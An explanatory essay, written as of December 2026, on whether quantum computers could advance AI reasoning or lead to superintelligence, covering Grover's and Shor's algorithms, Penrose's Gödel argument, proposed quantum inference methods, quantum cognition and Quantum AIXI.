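GPT-6 Astra and its rivals run on ordinary chips, which process information as bits that are either 0 or 1. Some researchers expect quantum computers to give machines new reasoning abilities, or even to lead to superintelligence, while others think quantum computing has almost nothing to do with intelligence. Part of the disagreement comes from a common misunderstanding of how quantum computers work.

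### Qubits, interference and measurement

The unit of quantum information is the *qubit*. It can be any quantum system with two distinct states, such as an atom with two energy levels that stand for 0 and 1. Until someone measures it, a qubit can be in a *superposition*, a weighted combination of 0 and 1. The weights, called *amplitudes*, can be negative or complex numbers, and the square of an amplitude's size is the probability of the corresponding result. A qubit with an amplitude of 0.6 for 0 and −0.8 for 1 has a 36% chance of giving 0 and a 64% chance of giving 1. Measurement yields one result and ends the superposition.

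Amplitudes can be negative, so they can cancel, which physicists call *interference*. Suppose a qubit starts at 0, and an operation gives both results an amplitude of about 0.71. Measuring it now would be like tossing a coin. But if the computer applies the same operation again without measuring, the qubit returns to 0 with certainty. Two routes lead to the result 1, with amplitudes of 0.5 and −0.5, and these cancel. The two routes to 0 have amplitudes of 0.5 each, which add to 1. A second coin toss can't undo the first in this way, because probabilities can't be negative.

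Two qubits have four possible results and so four amplitudes, three qubits have eight, and 50 qubits have about a quadrillion. A single operation can change all the amplitudes, but the computer cannot read them off. The popular idea that a quantum computer tries every answer at once and reads off the best is based on only the first of these facts. Spiropulu and Neven (2026), in *Quantum + AI = Quantum AI*, point out that a quantum computer can exchange only a comparatively small number of bits with the outside world. If it puts a trillion possible answers into an equal superposition, checks them all in one operation and then measures, it gets one answer at random, with the same one-in-a-trillion chance of being right as a blind guess.

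A useful quantum algorithm must make the amplitudes of wrong answers cancel before measurement. No known method does this quickly for every problem.

### Grover's search

In 1996 Lov Grover found a search method that works whenever a computer can check a proposed answer, though the gain is limited. If one of four items is right, each item starts with an amplitude of 0.5. A *query* (one use of the check) reverses the sign of the right item's amplitude, so the four amplitudes become 0.5, 0.5, −0.5 and 0.5, with an average of 0.25. The next operation reflects each amplitude across that average. The wrong items' amplitudes are 0.25 above it, so they drop to 0. The right item's amplitude is 0.75 below it, so it rises to 1, and a measurement is certain to find that item. Grover's method therefore needs one query, compared with an average of 2.5 for a classical search that checks one item at a time.

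With a trillion items, the right one starts with an amplitude of a millionth. Each round of the two operations adds about two millionths at first, and less as the amplitude gets close to 1. The best number of rounds is about π/4 × √N for N items, or about 785,000 for a trillion. A classical search needs half a trillion queries on average. If the quantum computer continues past the best number of rounds, the amplitude falls again, and after twice that number the chance of finding the right item is almost zero. If the computer were trying all the answers and keeping the best, extra rounds would not reduce its chance of success.

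Charles Bennett and colleagues proved in the 1990s that, without further information about where the answer is, no quantum algorithm can search a set of items in many fewer queries than the square root of the number of items. For a trillion items, that is about a million queries, so a quantum computer could not reliably find the answer in a few dozen.

A quantum search may take longer than a classical one even if it makes fewer queries. Suppose a classical computer makes a query every nanosecond, while a quantum computer needs a millisecond because it has to correct errors. The classical computer searches a trillion items in about eight minutes and the quantum computer in 13 minutes. With a million times as many items, the quantum computer takes nine days and the classical one 16 years, but a thousand classical processors can divide the work and finish in six days. Spiropulu and Neven likewise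 note that a gain of this size appears only in long computations.

### Problems with a useful structure

Quantum computers can do much better on problems with a pattern that interference can bring out. In 1994 Peter Shor found such a pattern in factoring, the task of splitting a whole number into smaller ones that multiply to give it. To see the pattern for 15, for example, we can divide the powers of 2 (2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and so on) by 15. The remainders are 2, 4, 8, 1, 2, 4, 8, 1, which repeat every four steps. Raising 2 to half that number of steps gives 2² = 4, and the numbers on either side of 4 are 3 and 5, the factors of 15.

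For a number with hundreds of digits, the remainders take too long to repeat for anyone to list them. Shor's algorithm instead puts a huge number of powers into superposition and arranges for the amplitudes to cancel unless they fit the length of the cycle. By Spiropulu and Neven's figures, a classical supercomputer would need trillions of years to factor a 2,048-bit number, while a large enough quantum computer would need hours.

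The time that the best published classical method needs grows faster than any polynomial but more slowly than a true exponential, so this speed-up isn't strictly exponential, though writers often call it that. No one has proved that a fast classical method is impossible.

Spiropulu and Neven count at least seventy known algorithms with some advantage in scaling. The gains vary greatly.

| Problem | Gain over known classical methods | Main limitation |
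|---|---|---|
| Search without structure | Square root of the number of queries | Pays off only in very long searches |
| Factoring | From trillions of years to hours for 2,048 bits | Needs a large, reliable machine |
| Simulating molecules and materials | Exponential in many cases | Classical approximations are sometimes good enough |
| Solving large sets of linear equations | Exponential in the number of unknowns | Loading the data and reading the result can use up the gain |

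Most computing tasks are not on any such list. In *Quantum Is Not the Answer to AI*, the physicist Orzel (2025) says that one could run the phone game Block Blast on a quantum computer, but also on a bag of pennies, since any collection of things with two states would work. The quantum computer would take the same steps as a phone, but far more slowly.

### The argument from quantum computing to superintelligence

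Grabowska and Gunia (2024), in *On quantum computing for artificial superintelligence*, name Nick Bostrom and Ben Goertzel among the writers who linked quantum computers to superintelligence, but both mentioned the idea only briefly. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, estimated that a computer would need between 10^14 and 10^17 operations a second to match the human brain, and expected improvements in conventional hardware to provide that speed. His only mention of quantum computing was the phrase "maybe quantum computing" in a note about the longer term. In 2013 Goertzel used the same phrase in a list of technologies he expected to contribute to a period of explosive change.

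Spiropulu and Neven go much further, predicting that AI will have become "Quantum AI" by the field's hundredth anniversary, in the 2050s. Both have a stake in this prediction, since Neven leads Google's quantum AI laboratory and Spiropulu co-founded a quantum networking company. Their most general argument is that the laws of physics determine which operations any information-processing system can carry out, so the most advanced AI will eventually use the richest set of operations that physics allows. But physics also allows nuclear-powered cargo ships, and nearly all cargo ships burn oil because it is cheaper. Whether AI uses quantum operations for most of its work will depend on what they cost and how much they help.

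To get from quantum computing to general or superhuman intelligence, one needs something like these four premises:

1. Classical computers cannot reach that level of intelligence, or cannot reach it at a practical speed and cost.
2. Quantum computers remove the obstacle.
3. The improvement applies to reasoning in general, rather than to a few kinds of problem.
4. Engineers can build quantum computers that are large and reliable enough.

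The claim that classical computers fall short looks much weaker now than it did in 2024. Grabowska and Gunia wrote that year that AI systems were specialised tools without general reasoning, and they saw no evidence that existing algorithms were close to general intelligence. Since then, single models on classical hardware have done research mathematics, operated computers and worked out unfamiliar games from scratch. Whether or not these models count as AGI, their progress did not require quantum hardware. This updates Grabowska and Gunia's description of AI but supports their main conclusion, that no evidence ties general intelligence to quantum effects. They also observe that people are bad at factoring large numbers, which would be surprising if the brain were a quantum computer.

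Whether superhuman intelligence would need quantum computers is a more open question, because classical machines may be too slow to solve some problem that matters to it. One famous argument holds that classical computers cannot match even human understanding, however fast they become.

### Penrose's argument from Gödel's theorem

The argument comes from the physicist Roger Penrose, who built on an earlier version by the philosopher J. R. Lucas. It relies on a theorem that Kurt Gödel published in 1931 about formal systems, which are sets of axioms and rules so exact that a computer can check every proof. For any such system that includes basic arithmetic, Gödel constructed a sentence that means, in effect, "this system cannot prove this sentence". If the system is consistent, meaning it never proves a contradiction, it cannot prove the sentence, so the sentence is true.

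In outline, Penrose argues as follows:

1. Suppose that some program produces exactly the mathematical truths that human mathematicians can establish.
2. Mathematicians can see that this program is consistent.
3. They can therefore see that its Gödel sentence is true.
4. The program cannot produce that sentence.
5. So mathematicians can establish something that the program cannot, which contradicts the supposition. No such program exists.
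6. The brain is a physical object, so some physical process in it must be beyond the power of any computer to simulate.

The assumption in step 1 is an idealisation, because real mathematicians make mistakes. Gottlob Frege founded arithmetic on axioms that seemed obviously true to him, until Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in them in 1902. A program that reproduced human reasoning, mistakes included, might be inconsistent, and Gödel's theorem applies only to consistent systems. Penrose replies that mathematicians can correct their errors, and that he means what they can establish in principle. This is fair, but it makes the argument about an ideal mathematician, so it is unclear whether the conclusion applies to anyone's brain.

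Step 2 is the weakest. As the philosopher Hilary Putnam pointed out in 1960, people can prove only that if the program is consistent, its Gödel sentence is true, and the program can prove that too. To prove the sentence true without that condition, mathematicians would have to know that the program is consistent, and a program equivalent to a human mind might be far too long for anyone to understand. Penrose thinks they could not doubt its consistency, because the program would contain only principles they already accept. But they might accept each principle individually and still fail to recognise the whole program as a list of their own beliefs.

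Without step 2, mathematicians cannot be sure of the Gödel sentence, so steps 3 and 5 fail as well. Step 4 is Gödel's theorem, provided the program is consistent. People have a limit similar to the program's. The philosopher C. H. Whiteley offered the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula", which everyone except Lucas can consistently assert. Nobody concludes from this that other people have a kind of understanding that Lucas lacks.

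Step 6 requires a physical process that no computer can simulate, and Penrose looks for one in a theory of quantum gravity that does not exist yet. He and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff suggested that the process takes place in microtubules, tiny tubes inside neurons. Grabowska and Gunia report the usual objection, that the brain is too warm and wet for quantum states to last long enough to affect thought. Bostrom also called the microtubule proposal "implausible".

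Spiropulu and Neven favour a different theory, which Neven helped to develop, in which a moment of consciousness occurs whenever a quantum superposition forms. They cite unpublished data suggesting that some isotopes of xenon are stronger anaesthetics than others. If other laboratories confirm this, it will be evidence about anaesthesia and perhaps about consciousness. It would not show that the brain uses quantum effects to reason, and a machine need not be conscious to be an AGI.

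Even if Penrose's argument were sound, it would rule out all machines that compute only what a Turing machine can, including ordinary quantum computers.

### Computing the uncomputable

There are problems that no Turing machine can solve. The best known is the halting problem, which is to decide whether any given program will eventually stop. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can always get this right. If one could, a programmer could write a second program that uses the first to predict whether the second will stop and then does the opposite, so the prediction would be wrong. Solving a problem like this would be *hypercomputation*.

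Some researchers have hoped to achieve hypercomputation with qubits, because an amplitude can take infinitely many values and so seems to hold infinite information. Grabowska and Gunia explain that this fails because a measurement can extract at most one bit from a qubit, as Alexander Holevo proved in 1973. Physics also appears to limit how much information fits into a finite space. Proposals for hypercomputation usually assume something infinite, such as perfectly precise measurements or infinitely many steps in a finite time.

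A classical computer can simulate a quantum computer by keeping track of its amplitudes. For 50 qubits, at 16 bytes per amplitude, this takes about 18 petabytes of memory, and each further qubit doubles the amount. The simulation soon becomes impractical, but a Turing machine has unlimited memory and time. So if superintelligence required hypercomputation, meaning the ability to compute what no Turing machine can, quantum computers could not provide it.

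This conclusion does not affect the case for speed-ups. A task that takes a trillion years is as computable as one that takes an hour, but it is useless in practice. Grabowska and Gunia blur this distinction when they write that, before Shor, factoring was impossible "in finite time on any machine". Trying every possible divisor always worked, but it took too long for large numbers. They also conclude that "quantum supremacy" does not appear feasible, because they associate it with solving unsolvable problems. The term usually refers to a quantum computer completing a task that no classical computer could finish in a reasonable time, and according to Spiropulu and Neven, Google's machines have done this.

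Grabowska and Gunia do address speed, but one of their arguments is weak. They use Holevo's theorem to cast doubt on quick quantum solutions to all *NP* problems, whose solutions are easy to check. The theorem limits how much a computer can output, but the answer to "does this problem have a solution?" is a single bit. The limit on Grover's search is better evidence, because it shows that a quantum computer would have to exploit the structure of such problems to solve them quickly. Most experts suspect it can't do this for the hardest ones, but nobody has proved it.

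### Speeding up reasoning in general

Quantum speed-ups would have to help with most of what a reasoner does to produce superintelligence, and there is little evidence that they would. Grabowska and Gunia discuss reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards by trial and error. Several studies found that quantum methods could make the agent's decisions quadratically faster. But if an agent spends 90% of its time waiting to see what its actions do, even instant decisions would save only 10% of the total time.

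Spiropulu and Neven's most striking example is an algorithm for training certain neural networks. For *t* passes through *n* training examples, they estimate that classical training takes about t × n² steps and the quantum version about n + t × log n. With ten passes and a trillion examples, classical training would take about 10^25 steps and the quantum version about 10^12. The speedup depends on *quantum random access memory*, which would make the whole dataset available in superposition. They acknowledge that large-scale memory of this kind is still an aspiration, and that protecting it from errors with acceptable overhead is an open problem. They also say nobody yet knows whether the theoretical advantages of the many other quantum versions of machine-learning methods matter in practice.

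Proposals for quantum reasoning are more persuasive when they describe a quantum computer as a programmable physics or chemistry laboratory. Interactions between electrons are hard to simulate on classical computers, so an AI that models molecules often has to learn from poor data. A quantum computer could supply better data, for example on the distances between atoms in a protein. With this instrument, an AI could discover things it otherwise couldn't, as a biologist can with a microscope. The AI could still reason on ordinary chips.

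### A faster classical algorithm for 3-SAT

The logic problem 3-SAT is a good test of whether quantum search helps with reasoning, because people can translate many planning, scheduling and proof problems into it. A 3-SAT formula is a list of conditions such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true", and the task is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies all of them. With *n* variables, there are 2^n assignments, and Grover's search over them needs about 2^(n/2) queries.

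Classical algorithms beat that growth rate long before 2026 by using the structure of the formula. *Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)*, an entry in a catalogue of open problems, gives the record as of August 2026. The table shows roughly what these growth rates mean for 100 variables, leaving out less important factors.

| Method | Growth | Steps for 100 variables |
|---|---|---|
| Try every assignment | 2^n | 10^30 |
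| Grover's search over all assignments | 1.414^n | 10^15 |
| Classical record, August 2026 | 1.307^n | 4 × 10^11 |
| Grover's method applied to that record | 1.143^n | 650,000 |

The last row is possible because the record algorithm makes random choices and retries until it succeeds. A quantum computer can search over those choices instead of the assignments. Quantum computers therefore still had a theoretical advantage on 3-SAT until October.

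That month OpenAI's AI found a classical algorithm whose running time is *subexponential*. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the main part of the bound as 2^(O(n log log n / √log n)). As *n* grows, this eventually falls below c^n for any fixed c greater than 1, including 1.414^n and 1.143^n. The result refuted the exponential time hypothesis, a 1999 conjecture that no such algorithm exists. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents another subexponential algorithm, discovered by an internal Claude model. Both algorithms also count the solutions, which is harder than deciding whether there are any, and both results have computer-checked proofs.

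For large enough formulas, a classical computer therefore beats Grover's search over all assignments, but those formulas are too large for any computer to store. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from OpenAI's paper that its algorithm is plain exhaustive search on every formula with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits. On any formula that people will meet in practice, the older classical algorithms are far better than the new one.

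According to Computational Complexity, the result also brings nothing new for some hard problems, including the travelling salesman problem and Subset Sum, which asks whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given total. The best classical methods for Subset Sum already take only about 2^(n/2) steps, the same as Grover's search over all the subsets.

Even so, the discovery weakens one of Spiropulu and Neven's arguments. They infer that AI without quantum computers won't be able to factor efficiently, because researchers have failed for about fifty years to find a fast classical factoring algorithm. Researchers had also failed for decades to find a subexponential algorithm for 3-SAT, and then AI found one. This doesn't make a fast factoring algorithm likely, but human failure is now weaker evidence that AI will also fail.

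### The state of quantum hardware

Errors are the main obstacle to building machines that deliver these speed-ups. Qubits lose their quantum properties when they interact with their surroundings, a process called *decoherence*. Grabowska and Gunia cite an IBM processor from 2021 whose qubits kept their state for about 0.11 milliseconds. To search a trillion items in that time, the processor would have to complete each of the 785,000 rounds of Grover's algorithm in about 0.14 billionths of a second.

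The usual remedy is *error correction*, which spreads the information in one reliable "logical" qubit over many physical ones. In most of the forecasts Grabowska and Gunia found, each logical qubit requires 1,000 or more physical qubits, so an algorithm that needs 1,000 logical qubits would require at least a million physical ones. They doubted that this was practical. They cite a 2023 experiment in which Google added 32 qubits and reduced the error rate by less than 4%. Their survey was already out of date when it appeared. It listed a 72-qubit Google chip among the largest quantum computers, but IBM had announced one with 433 qubits in 2022.

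By early 2026, according to Spiropulu and Neven, Google had demonstrated error correction. Its 105-qubit Willow processor had also calculated how information spreads in quantum systems, a task on which classical supercomputers could not match it. Spiropulu and Neven consider this the first AI-relevant algorithm for which a quantum computer outperformed classical supercomputers. They see it as relevant to AI because it could help determine the structure of molecules. AI has also contributed to this progress through AlphaQubit, a Google neural network that identifies errors in quantum computations more accurately than the best methods designed by people.

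They still describe quantum processors as noisy and the extra hardware for error correction as expensive. They write that researchers can't test most quantum machine-learning methods until quantum computers can handle datasets of a useful size. So far, AI has helped quantum computing more than the reverse.

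## Proposed quantum methods of inference

A quantum computer could help an AI by simulating molecules while the AI reasons on ordinary chips. Some researchers want the quantum computer to do the reasoning too. In their designs, the qubits represent the starting points of a search, uncertain facts, characters in a story or logical propositions.

### Searching with rules in superposition

A *production system* stores a description of a situation and a list of if-then rules, and applies the rules until it reaches a goal. Tarrataca and Wichert (2015), in *A Quantum Production Model*, give the example of sorting the letters "edcba". One rule replaces "ba" with "ab", another replaces "ca" with "ac", and so on. After ten steps the string is "abcde" and no rule applies.

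All of a quantum computer's operations except measurement must be reversible, so it can't overwrite "ba" with "ab", because the original can't be recovered from "ab" alone. Tarrataca and Wichert therefore keep a record of every rule the system uses. The computer puts all the possible starting situations into superposition, applies a fixed number of rules, and uses Grover's search to raise the amplitudes of those that reach the goal. With 1,024 starting situations, an ordinary computer may have to run the rules 1,024 times, while the quantum computer needs about 32 rounds of Grover's search.

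Tarrataca and Wichert calculate that each bit in the record divides this gain by about 1.4, so a ten-bit record would cancel it. Recording ten steps with a choice of ten rules at each step takes 34 bits. But this penalty seems avoidable. Once the computer has marked the successful starting situations, it can run the rules backwards to clear the record, then search over the starting situations alone. Running the rules backwards roughly doubles the work in each round.

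The remaining advantage is only over blind search, because Tarrataca and Wichert assume a problem with no structure that a program could exploit. Many problems have such structure, as the classical algorithms for 3-SAT show. Tarrataca and Wichert also did not run their design on hardware or in simulation.

### Bayesian networks

A *Bayesian network* represents uncertain facts and the direct influences between them. In a medical network, a disease might influence both a fever and a test result. Each fact has a table that lists its probability for every combination of values of its *parents*, the facts that directly influence it.

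Suppose a doctor wants to know how likely it is that a patient with a fever and a positive test has the disease. In *rejection sampling*, a program generates imaginary patients from the tables, discards those who don't match the evidence, and counts how many of the rest have the disease. If one imaginary patient in 10,000 matches, the program must generate 10,000 on average to get one it can use.

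In *Quantum Inference on Bayesian Networks* (2014), Low, Yoder and Chuang proved that a quantum computer can do this with roughly the square root of that effort. Each qubit represents one fact, and a series of rotations gives every possible patient an amplitude equal to the square root of that patient's probability. The matching patients start with a combined amplitude of 0.01. About 80 rounds of Grover's two operations raise it to almost 1, and a measurement then yields one matching patient, drawn with the correct probabilities.

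For a network of n facts with at most m parents each, and evidence of probability P(e), the costs grow as follows:

classical: n × m / P(e)

quantum: n × 2^m / √P(e)

The proof's count of elementary operations includes those that prepare the amplitudes. Preparation is manageable because the network describes the distribution compactly. Forty yes-or-no facts have about a trillion combinations, but if no fact has more than three parents, the network's tables hold at most 320 probabilities.

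The number of parents is critical because of the factor 2^m. This table is for evidence with a probability of 1 in 10,000 and leaves out constant factors.

| Most parents of any fact | Classical cost per fact | Quantum cost per fact | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20,000 | 400 | Quantum 50 times faster |
| 5 | 50,000 | 3,200 | Quantum 16 times faster |
| 10 | 100,000 | 102,400 | About equal |
| 15 | 150,000 | 3,276,800 | Quantum 22 times slower |

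The gain also shrinks when the evidence is common, because fewer samples are rejected. The proof compares the quantum method only with classical rejection sampling.

The doctor also needs more than one matching patient, because estimating a probability with a typical error of one percentage point can take 2,500 of them. *Speedup Chip Yield Analysis by Improved Quantum Bayesian Inference* (2025) points out that the method offers no quantum speed-up for this repetition.

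In *Quantum Bayesian Networks Can Speed up Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Environments*, Cunha, Ramôa and colleagues (2025) apply the method to an agent that must update its beliefs as it acts. They find no speed-up if the agent can observe the environment fully, because it then has no samples to reject. In one of their two simulated problems, the agent must choose between two doors, one with a tiger behind it and the other with treasure. It can listen before choosing, but mishears 15% of the time. The quantum agent did better than its classical counterpart with the same number of samples. This comparison assumes that a quantum sample requires no more resources than a classical one, and Cunha and colleagues note that other classical methods may be more efficient than the one they tested.

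In *QANTIS*, Eker, Arslan and colleagues (2026) ran the tiger problem on IBM quantum processors. Suppose the agent is 97% sure that the tiger is on the left, but then hears it on the right. The probability of hearing this is 0.97 × 0.15 + 0.03 × 0.85 = 0.171, so the agent's confidence that the tiger is on the left should fall to 0.1455/0.171, or 85.1%. The hardware gave 84.9%. One round of amplification raised the share of usable runs from 17.9% to 90.7%.

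The experiment shows that the mechanism works on a real machine. But each amplified run prepares the state three times instead of once, so the gain per preparation is about 1.7 rather than 5. The inference can also be done with one line of arithmetic, and Eker and colleagues do not claim any time savings. Their full 11-qubit circuit was too long for the hardware. When they ran the problem for eight consecutive steps, they used a simpler circuit without amplification. They also tried a different quantum method for matching sensor readings to moving targets. It reached only 64.1% of the best possible result, while an ordinary algorithm quickly found the best one.

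### Stories as circuits

*Quantum natural language processing* represents words by quantum states and operations. Duneau, Bruhn and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable and interpretable quantum natural language processing*, tested it on Quantinuum's H1-1 processor, whose qubits are electrically trapped ions. The test used stories containing sentences such as "Alice walks north" and "Bob follows Alice". A quantum state represents each character, and each verb is an operation on the characters involved. "Follows" acts on two characters and can *entangle* them, so that neither has a separate state.

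To ask whether Bob and Alice are going in the same direction, the researchers write two statements, one saying that they are and one saying that they aren't. The computer measures how much each statement's quantum state overlaps with the story's and chooses the answer with the larger overlap.

The researchers used an ordinary computer to learn the operations from short stories, which had up to eight characters in one dataset. They then combined the same operations into larger circuits for stories with up to 30 characters, and accuracy did not fall. GPT-4 and two kinds of neural network that the researchers trained did no better than guessing on stories longer than those in the training set.

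The quantum model therefore beat some classical models, but a parser had already divided each sentence into characters and actions, and the researchers built this structure into the circuit. An ordinary program with the same parser could solve the task perfectly by recording each character's direction and updating it after every sentence. GPT-4's failure is also weak evidence about the language models of late 2026.

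*Quantum Algorithms for Compositional Text Processing* (Laakkonen, Meichanetzidis and Coecke, 2024), which gives the theory behind the experiment, proves that answering questions with models of this kind is, in general, at least as hard as any problem that quantum computers can solve efficiently. Ordinary computers therefore probably can't evaluate large versions. But Laakkonen and colleagues say they are not claiming that the questions are hard to answer by other means. They use the model mainly because people can inspect the meaning of each part. They also describe a quadratic speed-up for comparing texts, but it depends on assumptions about the data that they had not yet checked.

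Others have suggested using quantum search to train or run large language models faster. In *Quantum Artificial Intelligence*, Klusch, Lässig and colleagues (2024) found that researchers had discussed this idea but not demonstrated it.

### An inference in a reasoning circuit

Kiruluta (2025), in *Quantum Circuit Reasoning Models*, proposes a circuit that represents logic directly. Each proposition is a qubit, with 0 for false and 1 for true. The circuit has three kinds of layer, which it can repeat:

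- **Rules** rotate the qubit for a conclusion when its premises are true.
- **Penalties** change the sign, or more generally the complex phase, of the amplitudes of contradictory combinations.
- **Mixing** rotates the qubits individually, so that amplitudes can combine or cancel.

An ordinary computer adjusts the angles until the circuit's answers match a set of training examples.

Take the propositions A, "it is raining", and B, "the street is wet", and the rule "if A, then B". Suppose the chance of rain is 80% and B starts as false. Kiruluta writes such a rule as

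exp(−i × θ/2 × P_A X_B),

where P_A selects the cases in which A is true, X_B swaps true and false for B, and θ is the strength of the rule. (An earlier formula in the paper is not a valid quantum operation, because it doesn't preserve total probability.) At θ = 180° the rule has its full effect:

| Combination | Amplitude before | Amplitude after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rain, dry street | 0.447 | 0.447 | 20% |
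| No rain, wet street | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Rain, dry street | 0.894 | 0 | 0% |
| Rain, wet street | 0 | −0.894i | 80% |

The circuit gives an 80% probability that the street is wet. At θ = 90° the probability would be 40%, because the rule would then work only half the time. Both results match ordinary probability theory, because there is only one route to each final combination and so no interference.

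The rule also gives logically wrong results if B doesn't start as false. Because it swaps true and false, a street that is already wet becomes dry when it rains. If B starts with equal amplitudes for true and false, the rule has no effect on its probability at any strength. A correct rule would turn both "rain, dry street" and "rain, wet street" into "rain, wet street", but a reversible operation can't merge two states into one. An extra qubit storing B's old value would solve this, but Kiruluta's rule doesn't include one.

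Interference can remove contradictions, as Kiruluta expects, but it can also strengthen them. Suppose that two propositions can't both be true, and that all four combinations of truth values start with an amplitude of 0.5. The penalty changes the amplitude for "both true" to −0.5, which leaves its probability at 25%. If the mixing layer then rotates one qubit by 90°, the amplitude for "both true" cancels to zero, but so does the amplitude for "neither true", which the rule allows. If it rotates the qubit by 90° in the opposite direction, the probability of "both true" rises to 50%. Training therefore has to find angles that remove the contradiction.

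Kiruluta reports no experiment and no comparison with a classical method, and suggests starting with simulations of up to 12 propositions on ordinary computers. Twelve propositions have only 4,096 combinations of true and false, so an ordinary program could check them all one by one.

### The cost of loading data and reading answers

Preparing the state for the rain example takes only one rotation, but most data are harder to load. Thirty qubits have about a billion amplitudes, and setting them all to arbitrary values takes on the order of a billion operations. If the algorithm itself needs only a few thousand, loading the data takes nearly all the time. The Bayesian network and the stories avoid this delay because a short description generates all their amplitudes. Quantum random access memory could also avoid it, but nobody has built one on a large scale.

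Loading also introduces errors. *Learning Low-Energy Subspace Overlaps in Many-Body Systems* (2026) reports a simulation of a noisy IBM processor in which preparing a state took about 2,044 two-qubit operations. With an error rate of about 1% per operation, the chance of completing them all without an error is roughly one in 800 million, and the answers were close to random. The circuit that analysed the state needed only about 150 such operations. For a physics problem, the quantum computer could produce the state itself by simulating the physical system, but it would still have to load data such as a hospital's records.

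Reading the answer also takes a lot of computation, because each run gives only one result. The rain circuit returns "wet" or "dry", not "80%". Estimating the 80% with a typical error of one percentage point takes about 1,600 runs, and reducing the error to a tenth of a point takes 160,000. *Amplitude estimation* needs only about ten times as much work for ten times the precision, but it requires longer circuits.

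Acampora, Ambainis and colleagues (2025) explain in *Quantum computing and artificial intelligence* that quantum algorithms for solving large sets of linear equations lose their speed-up if the user needs the whole solution. With a million unknowns, reading it would take at least about a million runs. The speed-up can survive only if the user needs a few summary figures. Even then, the comparison with classical algorithms must be fair, because when researchers gave classical algorithms similarly convenient access to the data, the exponential advantage disappeared for several problems, including some used to recommend products.

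### The state of the evidence in December 2026

In a revision dated 1 December 2026, Acampora and 38 colleagues from AI and quantum technology call quantum reasoning "speculative". They write that for most proposals, nobody has shown that the quantum method can beat a classical inference engine. Any speed-up would have to come from interference, and they say nobody has demonstrated one.

The proof by Low and colleagues is compatible with it, because it concerns an error-free quantum computer and one classical method. The 2026 tiger experiment did use interference on real hardware, but it didn't save any time. Acampora and colleagues also mention a recent claim that a small quantum computer could classify a stream of data as well as an exponentially larger classical machine. That would greatly reduce the memory needed, but classifying data is a different task from drawing conclusions from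 rules and evidence.

They want researchers to find a reasoning task with a provable quantum advantage, or to state that none is known. They also want comparisons with conventional language models, which they regard as the standard for machine reasoning.

### Quantum models of human judgement

*Quantum cognition* uses the mathematics of quantum probability to describe how people make judgements. Its calculations run on ordinary computers. One of its main subjects is how the order of survey questions affects answers.

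Suppose a survey asks whether a town's mayor is honest and whether the deputy mayor is. A quantum model represents a respondent's state of mind as an arrow and each possible answer as a direction. The probability of an answer is the squared cosine of the angle between the arrow and that direction. After the respondent answers, the arrow points in the direction of that answer.

Let the arrow start at 0°, with "yes" at 30° for the mayor and 60° for the deputy. Each "no" is at a right angle to its "yes". If the survey asks about the deputy first, cos² 60° = 25% say yes. If it asks about the mayor first, 75% say yes, which moves their arrows to 30°. Their arrows are then 30° from "yes" for the deputy, so 75% of them say yes again. The other 25% say no about the mayor, and 25% of them say yes about the deputy. In total, 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 62.5% say yes about the deputy when the survey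 asks about the mayor first.

| Question | Yes, if asked first | Yes, if asked second |
|---|---|---|
| Is the mayor honest? | 75% | 37.5% |
| Is the deputy honest? | 25% | 62.5% |

In the model, the order of the questions affects people's answers because the first answer alters the state of mind that produces the second. If people merely reported fixed answers, the order would make no difference. The model also predicts that 75% of people will give the same answer to both questions, whichever comes first, which a survey could check.

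The arrow represents a tendency to answer in a certain way, not a physical state of the brain, so the model doesn't require the brain to be a quantum system. An ordinary probability model can produce the same percentages if it also lets the first question change people's minds. The quantum model may still be useful if it fits many surveys with fewer adjustable numbers. It doesn't need quantum hardware, because the calculation involves only a few squared cosines.

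Kiruluta cites order effects in human reasoning as a reason to build reasoning machines from quantum circuits. But a model can describe people's inconsistencies accurately without being a good design for a machine. For example, people may rate a deputy's honesty differently if a survey asks about the mayor first, even though the order of the questions doesn't change how honest the deputy is.

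## Quantum versions of the ideal general agent

Quantum inference on a Bayesian network would speed up one part of an agent's reasoning, whereas *Quantum AIXI* (Perrier, 2025) redefines the whole agent. The paper starts from AIXI, Hutter's uncomputable ideal agent. Perrier argues that AIXI's definition is based on classical physics while the universe follows quantum mechanics. The paper therefore defines an ideal agent for a quantum universe, though Perrier acknowledges that nobody could build it.

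### Actions as operations, observations as measurements

Perrier keeps AIXI's overall plan but changes most of the parts.

| Part | AIXI | Quantum AIXI |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | A record of past actions and observations | A quantum state |
| Possible environments | Programs for an ordinary computer | Programs for a quantum computer |
| Action | A symbol sent to the environment | An operation on the environment |
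| Observation | A symbol received | The result of a measurement |
| Complexity | Length of the shortest program that produces the environment | Length of the shortest quantum program that approximates it |
| Belief | A weighted mixture of probabilities | A weighted mixture of quantum states |

Each of the agent's actions is either a reversible operation, which reveals nothing, or a measurement. The reward is an ordinary number that depends on the result and on the agent's previous state. If every environment and measurement behaves classically, Quantum AIXI reduces to AIXI.

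The agent chooses actions with a value function, which in simplified form is

V(state) = the maximum, over actions, of Σ P(k) × [reward(k) + γ × V(state after k)].

The sum runs over the possible measurement results k, and γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The formula is similar to AIXI's but differs in "state after k", because a quantum measurement changes the environment.

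Suppose a qubit has amplitudes of 0.71 for both 0 and 1. In the first round, the agent may measure the qubit or leave it alone. In the second round, it must apply the operation that turns this superposition back into a certain 0, then measure the qubit, and it earns a reward of 1 if the result is 0. If it left the qubit alone in the first round, it is certain to earn the reward. If it measured the qubit in the first round, the qubit became an ordinary 0 or 1, the operation makes both results equally likely, and the expected reward is 0.5. The first measurement therefore halves the expected reward, whereas looking at a coin that has already landed would never lower a rational agent's expected reward.

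### The limits on quantum induction

AIXI learns by Solomonoff's method of prediction, whose predictions provably become accurate in any computable environment. Perrier states a similar theorem for the quantum version. Under certain conditions, the expected distance between the agent's belief and the true state after t rounds would be at most a constant divided by t, where the constant depends mainly on the complexity of the environment.

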